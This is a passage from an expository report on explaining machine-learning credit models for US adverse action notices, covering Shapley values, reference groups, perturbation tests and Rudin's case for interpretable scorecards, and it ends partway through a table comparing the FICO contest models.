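When the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, the values are 0.10 for utilization and 0.41 for delinquency. These are averages over four groups, weighted by each group's share of applicants. Against the 18 percent with neither problem, the values are 0.50 for utilization and 0.30 for delinquency. Against the 72 percent with only high utilization, they are 0 and 0.50, and against the 2 percent with only a delinquency, they are 0.70 and 0. Against the 8 percent with both problems, both values are 0 because there is no difference to explain.

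Delinquency now ranks first by a wide margin. Most applicants also have high utilization, so it does little to set this one apart. The linear proxy would give the same order for this comparison. Whether a proxy correctly identifies the main reason can therefore depend on the reference group.

Shapley methods also differ in how they fill in the inputs that the applicant has not yet "revealed". The interventional approach takes them from the reference group regardless of the values already revealed, while the conditional approach takes only values that tend to occur with those already revealed. Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a model that recommends hiring movers only if they are men, in a population where every good lifter is a man. The interventional approach gives lifting ability no credit, since the model does not use it. The conditional approach divides the credit equally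 between lifting ability and sex, because a candidate who lifts well must be a man.

The interventional approach is easier to defend for American notices, because the reasons given must be factors the model actually scored. But it can create impossible records, such as one with one person's card balance, another person's limit, and a utilization rate that matches neither. The model may score such records strangely. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with this by always replacing balance, limit and utilization together.

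The main drawback of exact Shapley values is that the number of model runs doubles with every additional input. Sudjianto and Burakov's six blocks required 64 runs for each reference, or 3,200 for an applicant compared with 50 people. Twenty separate inputs would require more than a million runs per reference. Methods designed for decision trees use the trees' structure to run much faster, and other methods examine only a sample of the orders in which inputs can be added.

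Sampling can make the results unreliable. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of bicycle rentals with 100 randomly chosen references and estimated that the hour of the day contributed −10 rentals. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so the effect could have been in either direction. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1. A lender that uses a sample should check that the gap between its last listed reason and the next one is larger than the sampling error.

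An average contribution can mislead even when it is calculated exactly. In the bicycle example, the hour's average contribution was close to zero, but the hour had the largest contribution in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so the effects canceled out in the average. A lender can catch this by checking how much each feature's contribution varies across the reference group.

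### Integrated gradients

A neural network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, so software can calculate its gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up these rates along a straight line from a reference r to the applicant x:

> IGₖ = (xₖ − rₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xₖ dt

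The variable t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference.

Applying this to the example requires letting U and D take any value between 0 and 1. U and D rise together along the line from neither problem to both. The rate of change for utilization is 0.30 + 0.40D, which averages 0.50 along the line, and the rate for delinquency is 0.10 + 0.40U, which averages 0.30. These averages equal the Shapley values, but the two methods do not always agree. If the interaction were U²D instead of UD, integrated gradients would attribute two-thirds of the interaction to utilization, while Shapley values would still attribute half.

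Integrated gradients suits neural networks with many inputs because the computation grows with the number of points on the line and the number of references, rather than doubling with each added input. In its standard form, the method does not suit boosted trees, because their output changes in steps and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps. FinRegLab notes that researchers have proposed extensions for such models.

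The reference needs particular care because a credit file filled with zeros is not neutral in the way a black image can be for an image model. Zero utilization may be a sign of risk, and a credit history of zero months certainly is. FinRegLab suggests drawing references repeatedly from approved applicants and averaging the results. The straight line from the reference to the applicant is also a choice, and it may pass through combinations of values that no real applicant has.

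Mathematical guarantees do not settle either choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that contributions still add up correctly along other paths, so a correct total does not show that the path was sensible. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique. It shows that other sets of assumptions do single out the method, but a lender would still have to argue that those assumptions suit a credit decision.

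### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the file that would have altered the decision:

> minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ cutoff

Here x is the applicant's file, x′ is the altered file, and d measures the size of the change. With a cutoff of 0.50, the refused applicant would have passed with either lower utilization or no delinquency. At 0.30, only lower utilization would have been enough on its own. At 0.15, she would have needed both changes. A counterfactual can therefore change when the lender adjusts its cutoff, even if the model stays the same.

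Counterfactuals suit applicants who want to know what to do next. Checking one takes a single model run, but finding the smallest change that would alter the decision can take many runs when there are hundreds of inputs. "Smallest" also has no obvious meaning when the inputs are in different units. The lender has to decide, for instance, how many months of credit history count as much as ten percentage points of utilization.

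Nair and colleagues regard the nearest approved point as the most favorable reference for the applicant, but they mention two difficulties. The lender estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so an applicant who makes exactly the suggested change could still be refused after the model is retrained. The reference also differs for every applicant, so the lender may find it hard to explain its approach consistently to many customers.

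They also suggest searching only among changes that an applicant can make more easily. In the example, the lender would then mention utilization, since nobody can undo a delinquency. This advice is helpful but doesn't fully explain the decision, so it can supplement a list of principal reasons but should not replace it.

### What American lenders use

FinRegLab's April 2026 framework is the best public account of current practice. It reflects the experience of large banks, though they do not necessarily endorse every technique in it, and it is not a regulator's ruling.

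FinRegLab concludes that the linear proxies some lenders once used cannot accurately measure each variable's importance to the real model and "should not be used for generating adverse action notices". It does not tie this conclusion to a particular experiment, but the two-variable example shows that the objection is sound in principle, because a proxy can have an excellent fit and make no wrong decisions but still give the wrong main reason.

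Shapley methods are now common, and lenders often match the version to the model. For XGBoost models, they frequently choose the Interventional Tree Explainer, a form of SHAP that FinRegLab says explains tree models more accurately than the faster default. Some lenders have begun to handle similar or correlated variables with Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped inputs.

A lender cannot defend its reasons just by saying that it uses SHAP, because the software offers many options, some of which suit a given model or task better than others. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examined a procedure proposed by a US bank. The bank would group inputs into factors, calculate baseline Shapley values against an approved reference, and name the factors with the largest contributions. The paper found that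 the purpose and rules of adverse action notices justified some of the bank's choices, but that neither these nor the mathematics of Shapley values settled the others.

Some lenders also have to decide which model to explain. A bank may use a machine learning model only to reconsider applicants whom its traditional model has refused. Many such banks explain the traditional model, since it made the negative decision. Others explain the machine learning model, on the grounds that it was the applicant's last chance of approval. FinRegLab reports that few try to combine the two, because the calculations are complicated.

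### Choosing the reference group

The official commentary on American credit law accepts comparisons with applicants who just passed and with all applicants. FinRegLab finds that many lenders choose their reference group from approved applicants, while some use everyone who applied. Others measure how far an applicant fell short of the highest score the model can give. In the two-variable example, these choices produce very different values:

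| Reference group | Utilization | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible applicants (neither problem) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Approved applicants closest to the cutoff (high utilization only) | 0 | 0.50 |
| All approved applicants | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| All applicants | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Utilization comes first only when the lender compares the applicant with the best possible applicants. This comparison is practical because it stays the same when the lender changes its cutoff. But it can emphasize differences that have little to do with approval, since most approved applicants have flaws too. Nair and colleagues say that reference values at or near the maximum are common practice, but that values closer to the middle, such as the median, are arguably more reasonable.

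Comparing the applicant with those closest to the cutoff shows why she failed when people with similar scores passed. But it gives utilization no weight, even though lower utilization alone would have got her approved. A lender that used this comparison could accurately report why she scored worse than those people and still omit the problem she could most easily fix.

Merrick and Taly found a less extreme version of the same effect with real loan data. They built a model from Lending Club data and explained why it would have rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower with all applications, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the predicted risk, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income contributed almost nothing. Including other rejected applications in the comparison had hidden the effect of those three features. When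 they compared the borrower with accepted applications only, each of the three contributed between 0.02 and 0.03, and recently opened accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11.

The choice of reference group can affect an explanation more than small errors in the model. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit files, comparing each refused applicant with the most similar people who had just passed, instead of a random selection of them, changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Keeping the references the same but replacing the fitted model with the true formula for risk changed the leading reason for about 7 percent. A real lender's figures would differ, but these results suggest that validators should examine the choice of references at least as closely as the accuracy of the model.

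A reference group that suits a credit notice may be wrong for another purpose. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* argues against using the average candidate to test for discrimination. It compares candidates with the group selected most often, to find out whether someone would have been treated differently as a member of that advantaged group. A refused borrower wants to know why other people got the loan, so approved applicants are usually the more natural comparison for a credit notice.

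Lenders should be wary of letting the software choose the reference group. By default, many SHAP tools use a random sample of the development data, which roughly means comparing the applicant with everyone in that data. If a developer accepts the default without noticing, the bank ends up with a reference group that nobody considered. If a second group often gives a different main reason, the lender can include the leading reasons from both comparisons.

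### Grouping related variables

A machine learning model may contain dozens of variables that measure nearly the same thing. If a lender simply listed the four variables with the largest contributions, they could all describe one problem. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with these contributions:

| Variable | Contribution | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
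| Store card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Store card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Utilization today | 0.10 | Utilization too high |
| Average utilization, last six months | 0.10 | Utilization too high |
| Total unsecured credit | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
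| Bankruptcies, last five years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |

Without grouping, the applicant would learn only about the delinquencies. After grouping, delinquencies total 0.70, utilization 0.20, and unsecured balances and bankruptcies 0.10 each, so the notice can mention all four.

Most lenders calculate a contribution for each variable, then add up the contributions in each group. FinRegLab considers this addition valid for Shapley values, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum generally differs from the value the group would get if the method treated it as a single input. Suppose 0.30 of extra risk arises only when an applicant has all three of a late bank card payment, a late store card payment and high utilization. If the method treats them as three inputs, each gets 0.10, so the late payments together get 0.20. If it treats the two late payments as one input, they get 0.15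 together and utilization gets 0.15.

Both calculations divide up the same total, so neither is simply a mistake. But splitting a problem into more variables can give it a larger share of the blame, which seems hard to justify when the applicant sees only one reason. Calculating the values by group avoids this, usually requires fewer model runs, and doesn't create impossible combinations within a group. But it doesn't show which variable in the group was responsible, so if a group contains balance, limit and utilization, the lender can't tell from the group's contribution whether to write "high balance" or "low limit".

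Grouping can also hide what mattered. In FinRegLab's example, the notice would refer to delinquencies on "credit card accounts", which covers bank cards and store cards. Suppose the applicant paid her bank card late and has never had a store card, but her file wrongly lists a store card delinquency. She would probably assume the notice referred to the late payment she remembered, and miss the error.

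Contributions within a group can also cancel out. If a high balance on one type of loan adds 0.15 to an applicant's risk and a good record on another type subtracts 0.13, a group containing both adds only 0.02 and will probably be left off the notice. That may be sensible if the two variables measure the same underlying problem, but otherwise the notice could omit the factor that counted most heavily against the applicant. A very broad group such as "credit history" may instead collect enough small contributions to rank first for almost everyone, even though it gives them almost no information.

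FinRegLab recommends starting to group variables by looking at how developers created them. Several versions of one measurement, such as the average, minimum and maximum card balance, often belong together. Some lenders then look for correlated variables, but correlation alone does not justify a group. Income and debt might rise together, for example, but an applicant would need to check different records to correct them. With rare exceptions, each variable should belong to only one reason, so that the lender does not count its contribution twice.

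Codes for missing information are an exception. A model may use the value 999 to show that an applicant has no account of a certain type. If the explanation software treats 999 as an actual quantity, it can produce a misleading contribution. Even a correct contribution may need different wording, because "Too many months since your last card payment" would make no sense to someone who has never had a card. Lenders commonly treat such codes as separate variables with their own reasons.

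More detail can help some applicants and mislead others. FinRegLab suggests that "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" would help someone without a mortgage spot an error, but could lead another applicant to pay the mortgage first and neglect other debts that matter just as much. A lender could therefore reasonably prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". It should still keep every variable's contribution on file, so that when an applicant calls, an employee can say which account caused the problem.

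## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Once a lender has chosen a method, a reference group and a list of reasons, it still has to check whether the reasons are true of its model. Federal examiners reported in January 2025 that some auto lenders had not done this. The most direct check is a perturbation test, in which the lender improves the factors named in an explanation and sees whether the model's score improves.

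### The perturbation test

FinRegLab describes one version in its 2026 framework:

1. Score a sample of applicants, generate reasons for each, and keep the applicants whom the model would refuse.
2. Take one refused applicant and one stated reason, and list every variable behind that reason.
3. Pick a strong applicant at random (the donor) and copy the donor's values for those variables into the refused applicant's file. Leave everything else alone.
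4. Score the altered file and generate its reasons. The score should improve and the reason should drop in rank.
5. Repeat with other donors, and record the average improvement and its confidence interval.
6. Do the same for the other stated reasons, and for a large sample of refused applicants.
7. Try the reasons that ranked too low to appear on the notice. On average, they should improve the score less than the stated reasons did.

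The tester changes all the variables behind a reason together because changing one at a time can produce contradictory data. In FinRegLab's example, an applicant has two late bank card payments in the last 30 days and six in the last 90. If the tester set only the 90-day count to zero, the file would show two late payments in the last 30 days but none in the last 90.

This is the applicant from the grouping example, whose card delinquencies had a combined contribution of 0.70. The donor has no delinquencies. After the swap, the contributions look like this:

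| Reason | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Recent card delinquencies | 0.70 | 0 |
| Utilization too high | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Total of these reasons | 1.10 | 0.46 |

The delinquency reason disappears and the predicted risk of default falls, so the reason passes the test. The other three contributions rise slightly although their variables did not change, which is normal in a model with interactions, so the total falls by 0.64 instead of 0.70. A tester should therefore expect the score to improve by roughly, but not exactly, the size of the contribution.

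A better score after the swap is stronger evidence that the explanation matches the model than the reason disappearing. Baseline Shapley values give a variable no credit when the applicant's value equals the reference's, so if neither the donor nor the reference group has any delinquencies, the reason will disappear after the swap even if the original 0.70 was a mistake. The score comes directly from the model, so an error in the explanation software cannot affect it.

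The test result also depends on the choice of donors. In the two-variable model used earlier to compare methods, utilization contributed nothing when the lender compared the refused applicant with approved applicants closest to the cutoff. But if the donor has neither high utilization nor a delinquency, swapping utilization lowers the applicant's risk by 0.70, while swapping delinquency lowers it by only 0.50. The tester would conclude that the lender had missed the main reason, even though the lender had calculated the contributions correctly for its reference group.

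It makes sense to run the test first with donors from the lender's own reference group, to check whether the calculation is right. Running it again with the strongest applicants as donors shows whether the choice of reference group has hidden something the applicant would want to know.

### Why passing is not proof

FinRegLab cautions that the test does not provide "perfect ground truth", because several variables can express the same risk and variables can be related even when the lender has not grouped them. Suppose a missed payment appears in both the bank's own records and the credit bureau's, and the model refuses anyone with either entry. Correcting one entry doesn't change the refusal because the other remains, so both reasons fail the test even though the missed payment caused the refusal. A tester who suspects this can change both entries at once.

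A notice that names the wrong variable from a group can also pass the test, because swapping the whole group shows that something in it mattered but not which variable.

As with Shapley values, some altered files will describe unlikely people, such as someone with a recent bankruptcy and a spotless payment record copied from a donor file. The model may score these files strangely.

### How nine explanation tools performed

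FinRegLab developed its procedure from a study it conducted with Stanford researchers. The study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), tested nine explanation tools on real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Five of the tools came from technology companies, and the researchers built the other four from open-source software. The models included two that the study treated as simple (a logistic regression and a small neural network) and two that it treated as complex (an XGBoost model and a larger neural network with hundreds of inputs).

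Each tool had to name four factors behind the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants. To check those factors, the researchers first ran a perturbation test, in which they changed all four in a favorable direction and measured the change in predicted default. In a second, nearest-neighbor test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four factors. If the model would have approved that applicant, something other than the four factors must have contributed to the refusal. As a benchmark, they ran both tests on four randomly chosen factors.

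| How the tool chose factors | Neighbors approved, complex models | Neighbors approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted default, complex models | Change in predicted default, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (four tools) | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

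On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than chance at the nearest-neighbor test. In the perturbation test, "improving" the factors it had identified raised predicted default a little on average instead of lowering it. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP in the perturbation test. This is probably because LIME fits a straight line, which suits a logistic regression far better than it suits boosted trees.

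The remaining two tools used SHAP but ranked factors by absolute size, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the applicant's risk. They also performed poorly on the complex models, and one left 24 percent of neighbors approved. If a long credit history is the largest influence on an applicant's score, a tool that ranks factors this way will list it as a reason for refusal even though it helped her.

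Two of the three LIME tools also ranked factors by absolute size, which may explain some of LIME's poor results. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because even the best LIME tool left 20 percent of neighbors approved, compared with 6 percent for the worst of the four tools that used positive SHAP values.

Even with the good tools, changing the four factors they identified brought at most 15 percent of refused applicants under the approval threshold for the complex models. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of inputs, since changing four out of hundreds can rarely move a score far. FinRegLab's later version of the test addresses this by swapping whole groups of inputs.

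An accurate list of reasons for a denial can be a poor guide to getting a loan. The researchers also asked the companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the XGBoost model, the most successful tool's suggestions worked for 98 percent of applicants, but it suggested an average of 235 changes for each. Another tool suggested four changes, which worked for only 7 percent.

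The researchers then compared the tools with one another. On the complex models, two tools that used positive SHAP values typically agreed on 1.8 of the four factors, and two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. The figures Blattner and colleagues report are less encouraging than their statement that most disagreements among the better tools disappear when related variables are grouped. With 14 categories based on the type of information, such as utilization or age of account, agreement rose only from 1.8 to 2.3. It reached 3.1 with four broad categories of loan product, but some agreement is inevitable with so few categories.

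The study is good evidence that a lender with a complex model should prefer positive SHAP values to LIME for adverse action notices, but it doesn't show that any particular lender's setup is reliable. The credit bureau required the researchers to mask the names of some variables, so they could not test the wording of reasons. The models also had not been refined as a bank would refine its own, and the published results do not identify which company supplied which tool.

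### Tests with a known answer

Blattner and colleagues used real data, so they could compare tools with one another and with chance but could not say which factors truly mattered most. Alonso and Carbó, two economists at Spain's central bank, avoided this problem by using artificial data in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022). They generated 250 loan portfolios and decided in advance how informative each variable would be about default. A version of the study appeared in *Computational Economics* in November 2025.

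They made a variable less informative by giving defaulters and non-defaulters similar values, adding noise, moving values between borrowers or deleting some values. They then trained boosted trees and a neural network on each portfolio and ranked the variables using SHAP and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles a variable's values among borrowers and measures how much less accurate the model becomes.

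Alonso and Carbó scored these rankings against the true ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In the version of the score that gives the top ten variables 78 percent of the weight, SHAP averaged 0.66 on the boosted trees and permutation importance averaged 0.56. On the neural network, both averaged 0.56. SHAP's scores on the trees ranged from 0.34 on one portfolio to 0.87 on another. In one portfolio with 76 variables, SHAP identified the most important variable but ranked the second and third most important in 10th and 15th place.

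A lender should interpret these scores carefully, because Alonso and Carbó knew which variables mattered in the data, and the model may have relied on different ones. If the neural network failed to learn that a variable predicts default, a faithful explanation would rank that variable low and get a lower score as a result. This could be why both methods scored better on the boosted trees, which also predicted default more accurately. The study also tested rankings for a whole portfolio, so it is more relevant to a supervisor's questions than to explaining why a lender refused one applicant.

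The artificial variables were also almost uncorrelated, unlike those in real credit files. In *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, the same economists tested a portfolio in which the ten most important variables had an average correlation of 0.4. SHAP again identified the most important variable, and it ranked the second most important 3rd and the third most important 8th. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one portfolio.

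A bank can apply the same idea to its own model without inventing a whole portfolio. It can add a simple rule to a copy of the model, such as a penalty for applicants with more than five recent inquiries, and check whether the explanations for the affected applicants change accordingly. The bank knows exactly what the rule does, so it has a correct answer to compare the explanations with for at least that part of the model.

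### When methods disagree

In 2022 Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. They ran the six-method comparison mentioned earlier and interviewed data scientists. According to *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, the interviews showed that disagreement was common in everyday work and that people had no efficient way to make sense of it.

Later researchers have mostly looked for the causes of disagreement between explanation methods. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to two choices: how a method fills in the variables it hides, and how it divides up interactions. The first choice can matter even for a variable with a linear effect, if that variable is correlated with others. Methods that make different choices measure different things, so they can disagree and both be right.

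Sarpong and Commey turn this into a procedure for investigating a disagreement. The analyst first makes sure that both methods explain the same output and use the same variables or groups. For example, a method applied to the probability of default may not match one applied to its logarithm. The analyst then compares the reference groups and the way each method fills in hidden variables. Finally, the analyst estimates the sampling error by rerunning each method with many more samples. Sarpong and Commey consider the disagreement real only if the two methods still differ after these steps.

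Agreement between tools can also mislead. The best tools in the FinRegLab and Stanford study were all versions of SHAP, so they shared most of their assumptions and would tend to share any resulting errors. Comparing one SHAP package with another therefore tests the software more than the explanation. The perturbation test is a better check because a lender can run it on any list of reasons, whatever method produced the list.

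The reasons can also change when the explanation method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different kinds of models that made the same predictions and found that the explanations could still disagree. Blattner and colleagues found similar disagreement on a larger scale, although their models sometimes made different predictions. When tools using positive SHAP values were applied to the same applicants, only 30 percent of the factors they gave were the same for the XGBoost model and the larger neural network. A bank that replaces one model with another therefore has to test its reasons again, even if the new model approves and refuses the same people.

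### When small changes alter the reasons

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) warns that post-hoc explanations can be unstable, meaning that a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation. A lender can test for this by changing an applicant's income by a few dollars and generating the reasons again. If the main reason changes but the score doesn't, the explanation is unstable. If the score jumps too, the model may have a threshold at that income. In that case the explanation should change, and the developers should examine the threshold.

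A lender should also explain the same file several times without changing anything, because sampling error alone can reorder the reasons.

A customer's explanation can also be unstable because it depends on other customers' data. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) applied SHAP to a real credit risk database and concluded that this dependence on the rest of the portfolio was the method's main drawback. They pointed out that customers and regulators expect an explanation to stay the same as long as the customer does.

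In the two-variable model, for example, 80 percent of all applicants had high utilization, and comparing the refused applicant with all of them assigned 0.41 to delinquency and 0.10 to utilization. If that share fell to 30 percent, delinquency would get 0.32 and utilization 0.36. The main reason for her refusal would change from delinquency to utilization, although her file and the model had not changed. A lender that refreshes its reference group every month could therefore send two identical applicants different reasons a few weeks apart. The lender would do better to keep the group fixed, give it a version number, and change it only after testing how the change affects the reasons.

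### Five limitations and how to spot them

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques for supervisors to keep in mind. They do not say how to recognize each one, so the signs in the last column are this report's suggestions.

| Limitation | Meaning | Sign that a reviewer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not reflect how the model reached its decision | Fixing a stated reason barely moves the score, or fixing an unstated one moves it more |
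| Instability and sensitivity | Small changes in the input lead to very different explanations | The main reason changes when the tester reruns the software or makes a trivial edit, but the score stays the same |
| Inability to generalize | The explanation does not hold for a broader population | Reasons pass for typical applicants but often fail for those with short credit histories, or for applicants who came after the test |
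| No ground truth | Nobody has agreed on a measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete | The bank reports a single fidelity score, with no comparison to chance and no second test |
| Misleading interpretations | A false explanation can look plausible | Experienced staff find another applicant's reasons just as convincing as the real ones |

Checking for the last sign requires a small experiment. The reviewer gives loan officers a set of refused applications, half with their real reasons and half with reasons taken from other refused applications, and asks which ones have their real reasons. If the officers can't tell, their approval is very weak evidence that the explanations match the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate an opaque model so that its explanations mislead, but an ordinary reviewer is more likely to encounter an honest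 mistake that sounds sensible.

The problem of generalization is easy to miss because most test results are averages. Suppose the reasons given pass the test for 97 percent of refused applicants overall, but for only 70 percent of those with less than a year of credit history. If that group makes up 5 percent of refusals, it accounts for half the failures, which the overall figure would not show.

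### What the validation file should contain

No American regulator has published a required format for this evidence. FinRegLab reports that a few banks put the choice of explanation tool itself through their model risk management process, while others only consider it when they review the credit model. Either way, someone who was not involved in building the explanations should be able to repeat the tests from the file. It should include:

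- the version of the model, the explanation software and all its settings, including the reference group and any random seed
- the list that assigns each variable to a reason, and the wording of each reason
- perturbation results for every reason, with the number of applicants and donors, the average change in the score, its confidence interval, and how often an unstated reason would have improved the score more
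- the same results for randomly chosen variables and for variables closely correlated with the stated ones
- results of repeated runs and small edits
- separate results for applicants with short credit histories, for each loan product, and for people just below the cutoff
- some complete cases, from the applicant's data to the notice the applicant would receive
- every failure, what caused it, and who decided that it was acceptable

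The complete cases are meant to catch mistakes made after the calculation. For example, a perturbation test on the model's variables would not reveal that someone had attached "too few accounts" to the variable for too many accounts.

Reviewers often give sample size too little thought. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen notices and finds no false reasons, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, that would be 1,000 inaccurate notices. Computing time seldom justifies a small sample, and many lenders could probably test every refusal. Testing four stated reasons and ten unstated ones with 50 donors takes 700 model runs, compared with the 3,200 needed to calculate a single explanation in the six-block example described earlier.

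Testing should continue after launch. FinRegLab mentions lenders that check whether similar applicants receive similar reasons, watch for shifts in the reasons they give, and review complaints for signs of error. A shift can be the first sign of a broken data feed, though it may only mean that a marketing campaign has attracted different applicants. Lenders should repeat all the tests whenever they retrain the model, change the reference group or reword a reason.

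### Which failures should stop use

Some failures need only a repair. If the fourth and fifth reasons often swap ranks, the lender can state both. If two methods disagree because they use different reference groups, the lender can record which group it chose and why.

Other failures mean the lender is probably sending people false reasons. It should stop using an explanation method if the stated reasons do no better than random ones, as happened with some LIME results on complex models. It should also stop if fixing a stated reason regularly fails to improve the score and no related variable explains the failure, or if an unstated reason regularly matters more than the stated ones when the donors come from the lender's own reference group. The last case matters because American lenders may not leave out a principal reason. A lender should never have adopted a method that lists factors in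 the applicant's favor as reasons for refusal.

A lender should also stop if it cannot reproduce the reasons in old notices from its own records. The reasons may have been correct, but the lender can't show that, and if someone later finds an error, it can't tell which applicants were affected.

Deciding how many failures are too many is harder. A handful of failures in 10,000 tests may come from altered files that describe people who could not exist, and a reviewer can check those by hand. The lender should set the limit before it sees the results, because a team about to launch a model will find it easy to explain away any number.

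A lender that switches off the software still owes refused applicants their reasons, and it should not simply ask employees to supply them, as Massachusetts alleged that Earnest did. It is safer to keep the old scorecard ready and use it to make decisions until the explanations pass. The lender can then use its stored records to find the people who received false reasons and send them corrected notices. If the reasons keep failing after the lender has tried other methods and other reference groups, it will have to change the model.

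## Deciding when to require a simpler model instead

Some researchers think lenders should not use boosted trees for loan decisions, because a model that people can read directly predicts about as well and needs no surrogate. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that organizations should use inherently interpretable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone.

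### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations agree with the model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of them are incorrect. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the model.

Rudin's example of an explanation that tracks a model's outputs but gives false reasons for them is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

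Rudin is right that a simplified copy of a model is wrong somewhere, but many explanations don't try to copy the model. A counterfactual leaves out almost everything the model does, but it can be correct, and you can check it by running the model once.

The harm from an error in an explanation depends on who uses the explanation and whether anyone can find the error. A developer exploring a new model can tolerate a proxy that is wrong a tenth of the time, but a refused applicant can't, because she sees only her own explanation. The lender can easily find cases where a proxy and the trees give different scores, but it is much harder to find cases where they give the same score for different reasons.

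A bank that distrusts an explanation doesn't necessarily have reason to distrust the model, since it can still check the model's predictions against defaults. Rudin's inference from one to the other is more persuasive for conditions the bank has no data on, such as a severe recession.

An explanation method that is sometimes wrong is therefore unfit for use when every recipient needs a correct explanation and nobody can tell which ones are incorrect. A proxy used for adverse action notices has this problem, but a counterfactual that the lender has checked on the real model does not.

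Rudin also argues that lenders would lose little by switching to simpler models. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful, well-prepared inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. She theorizes that limited data usually allow many different models to perform almost equally well, and that a large enough collection of such models probably includes a readable one, but she says this still needs confirmation.

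If many models are equally good, however, the lender's choice among them can determine the reasons applicants receive. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning they largely duplicate one another. An interpretable model shows how it actually works, but another interpretable model with the same accuracy might have produced a different main reason for the same applicant.

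### The FICO contest

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, held a public contest in explainable machine learning. It released about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, with 23 facts about each applicant, and asked entrants to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Rudin says FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the readable model her team submitted instead.

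The team sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as delinquencies and the age of accounts, and built a small scorecard for each. A second layer combined the ten results:

> risk from group k = σ(bₖ + points for the inputs in group k)
>
> final risk = σ(b + Σ aₖ × risk from group k)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights aₖ and the constants come from the data.

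In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain how they kept a worse input value from lowering the predicted risk. One input is an external risk estimate on which higher values are safer. Applicants get points for each threshold their value falls below, and these points can't be negative. A value below 64 adds 0.782 points, below 71 another 0.748, below 76 another 0.595 and below 81 another 0.768, and everyone with a recorded value loses 1.094. An applicant with a value of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets a total of 1.799, while one with a value of 78 gets −0.326.

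The team compared models by accuracy and by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| One large scorecard with the same constraints | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression, banded inputs | 73.1% | 0.801 |
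| XGBoost, banded inputs | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original inputs | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression, original inputs | 69.9% | 0.771 |

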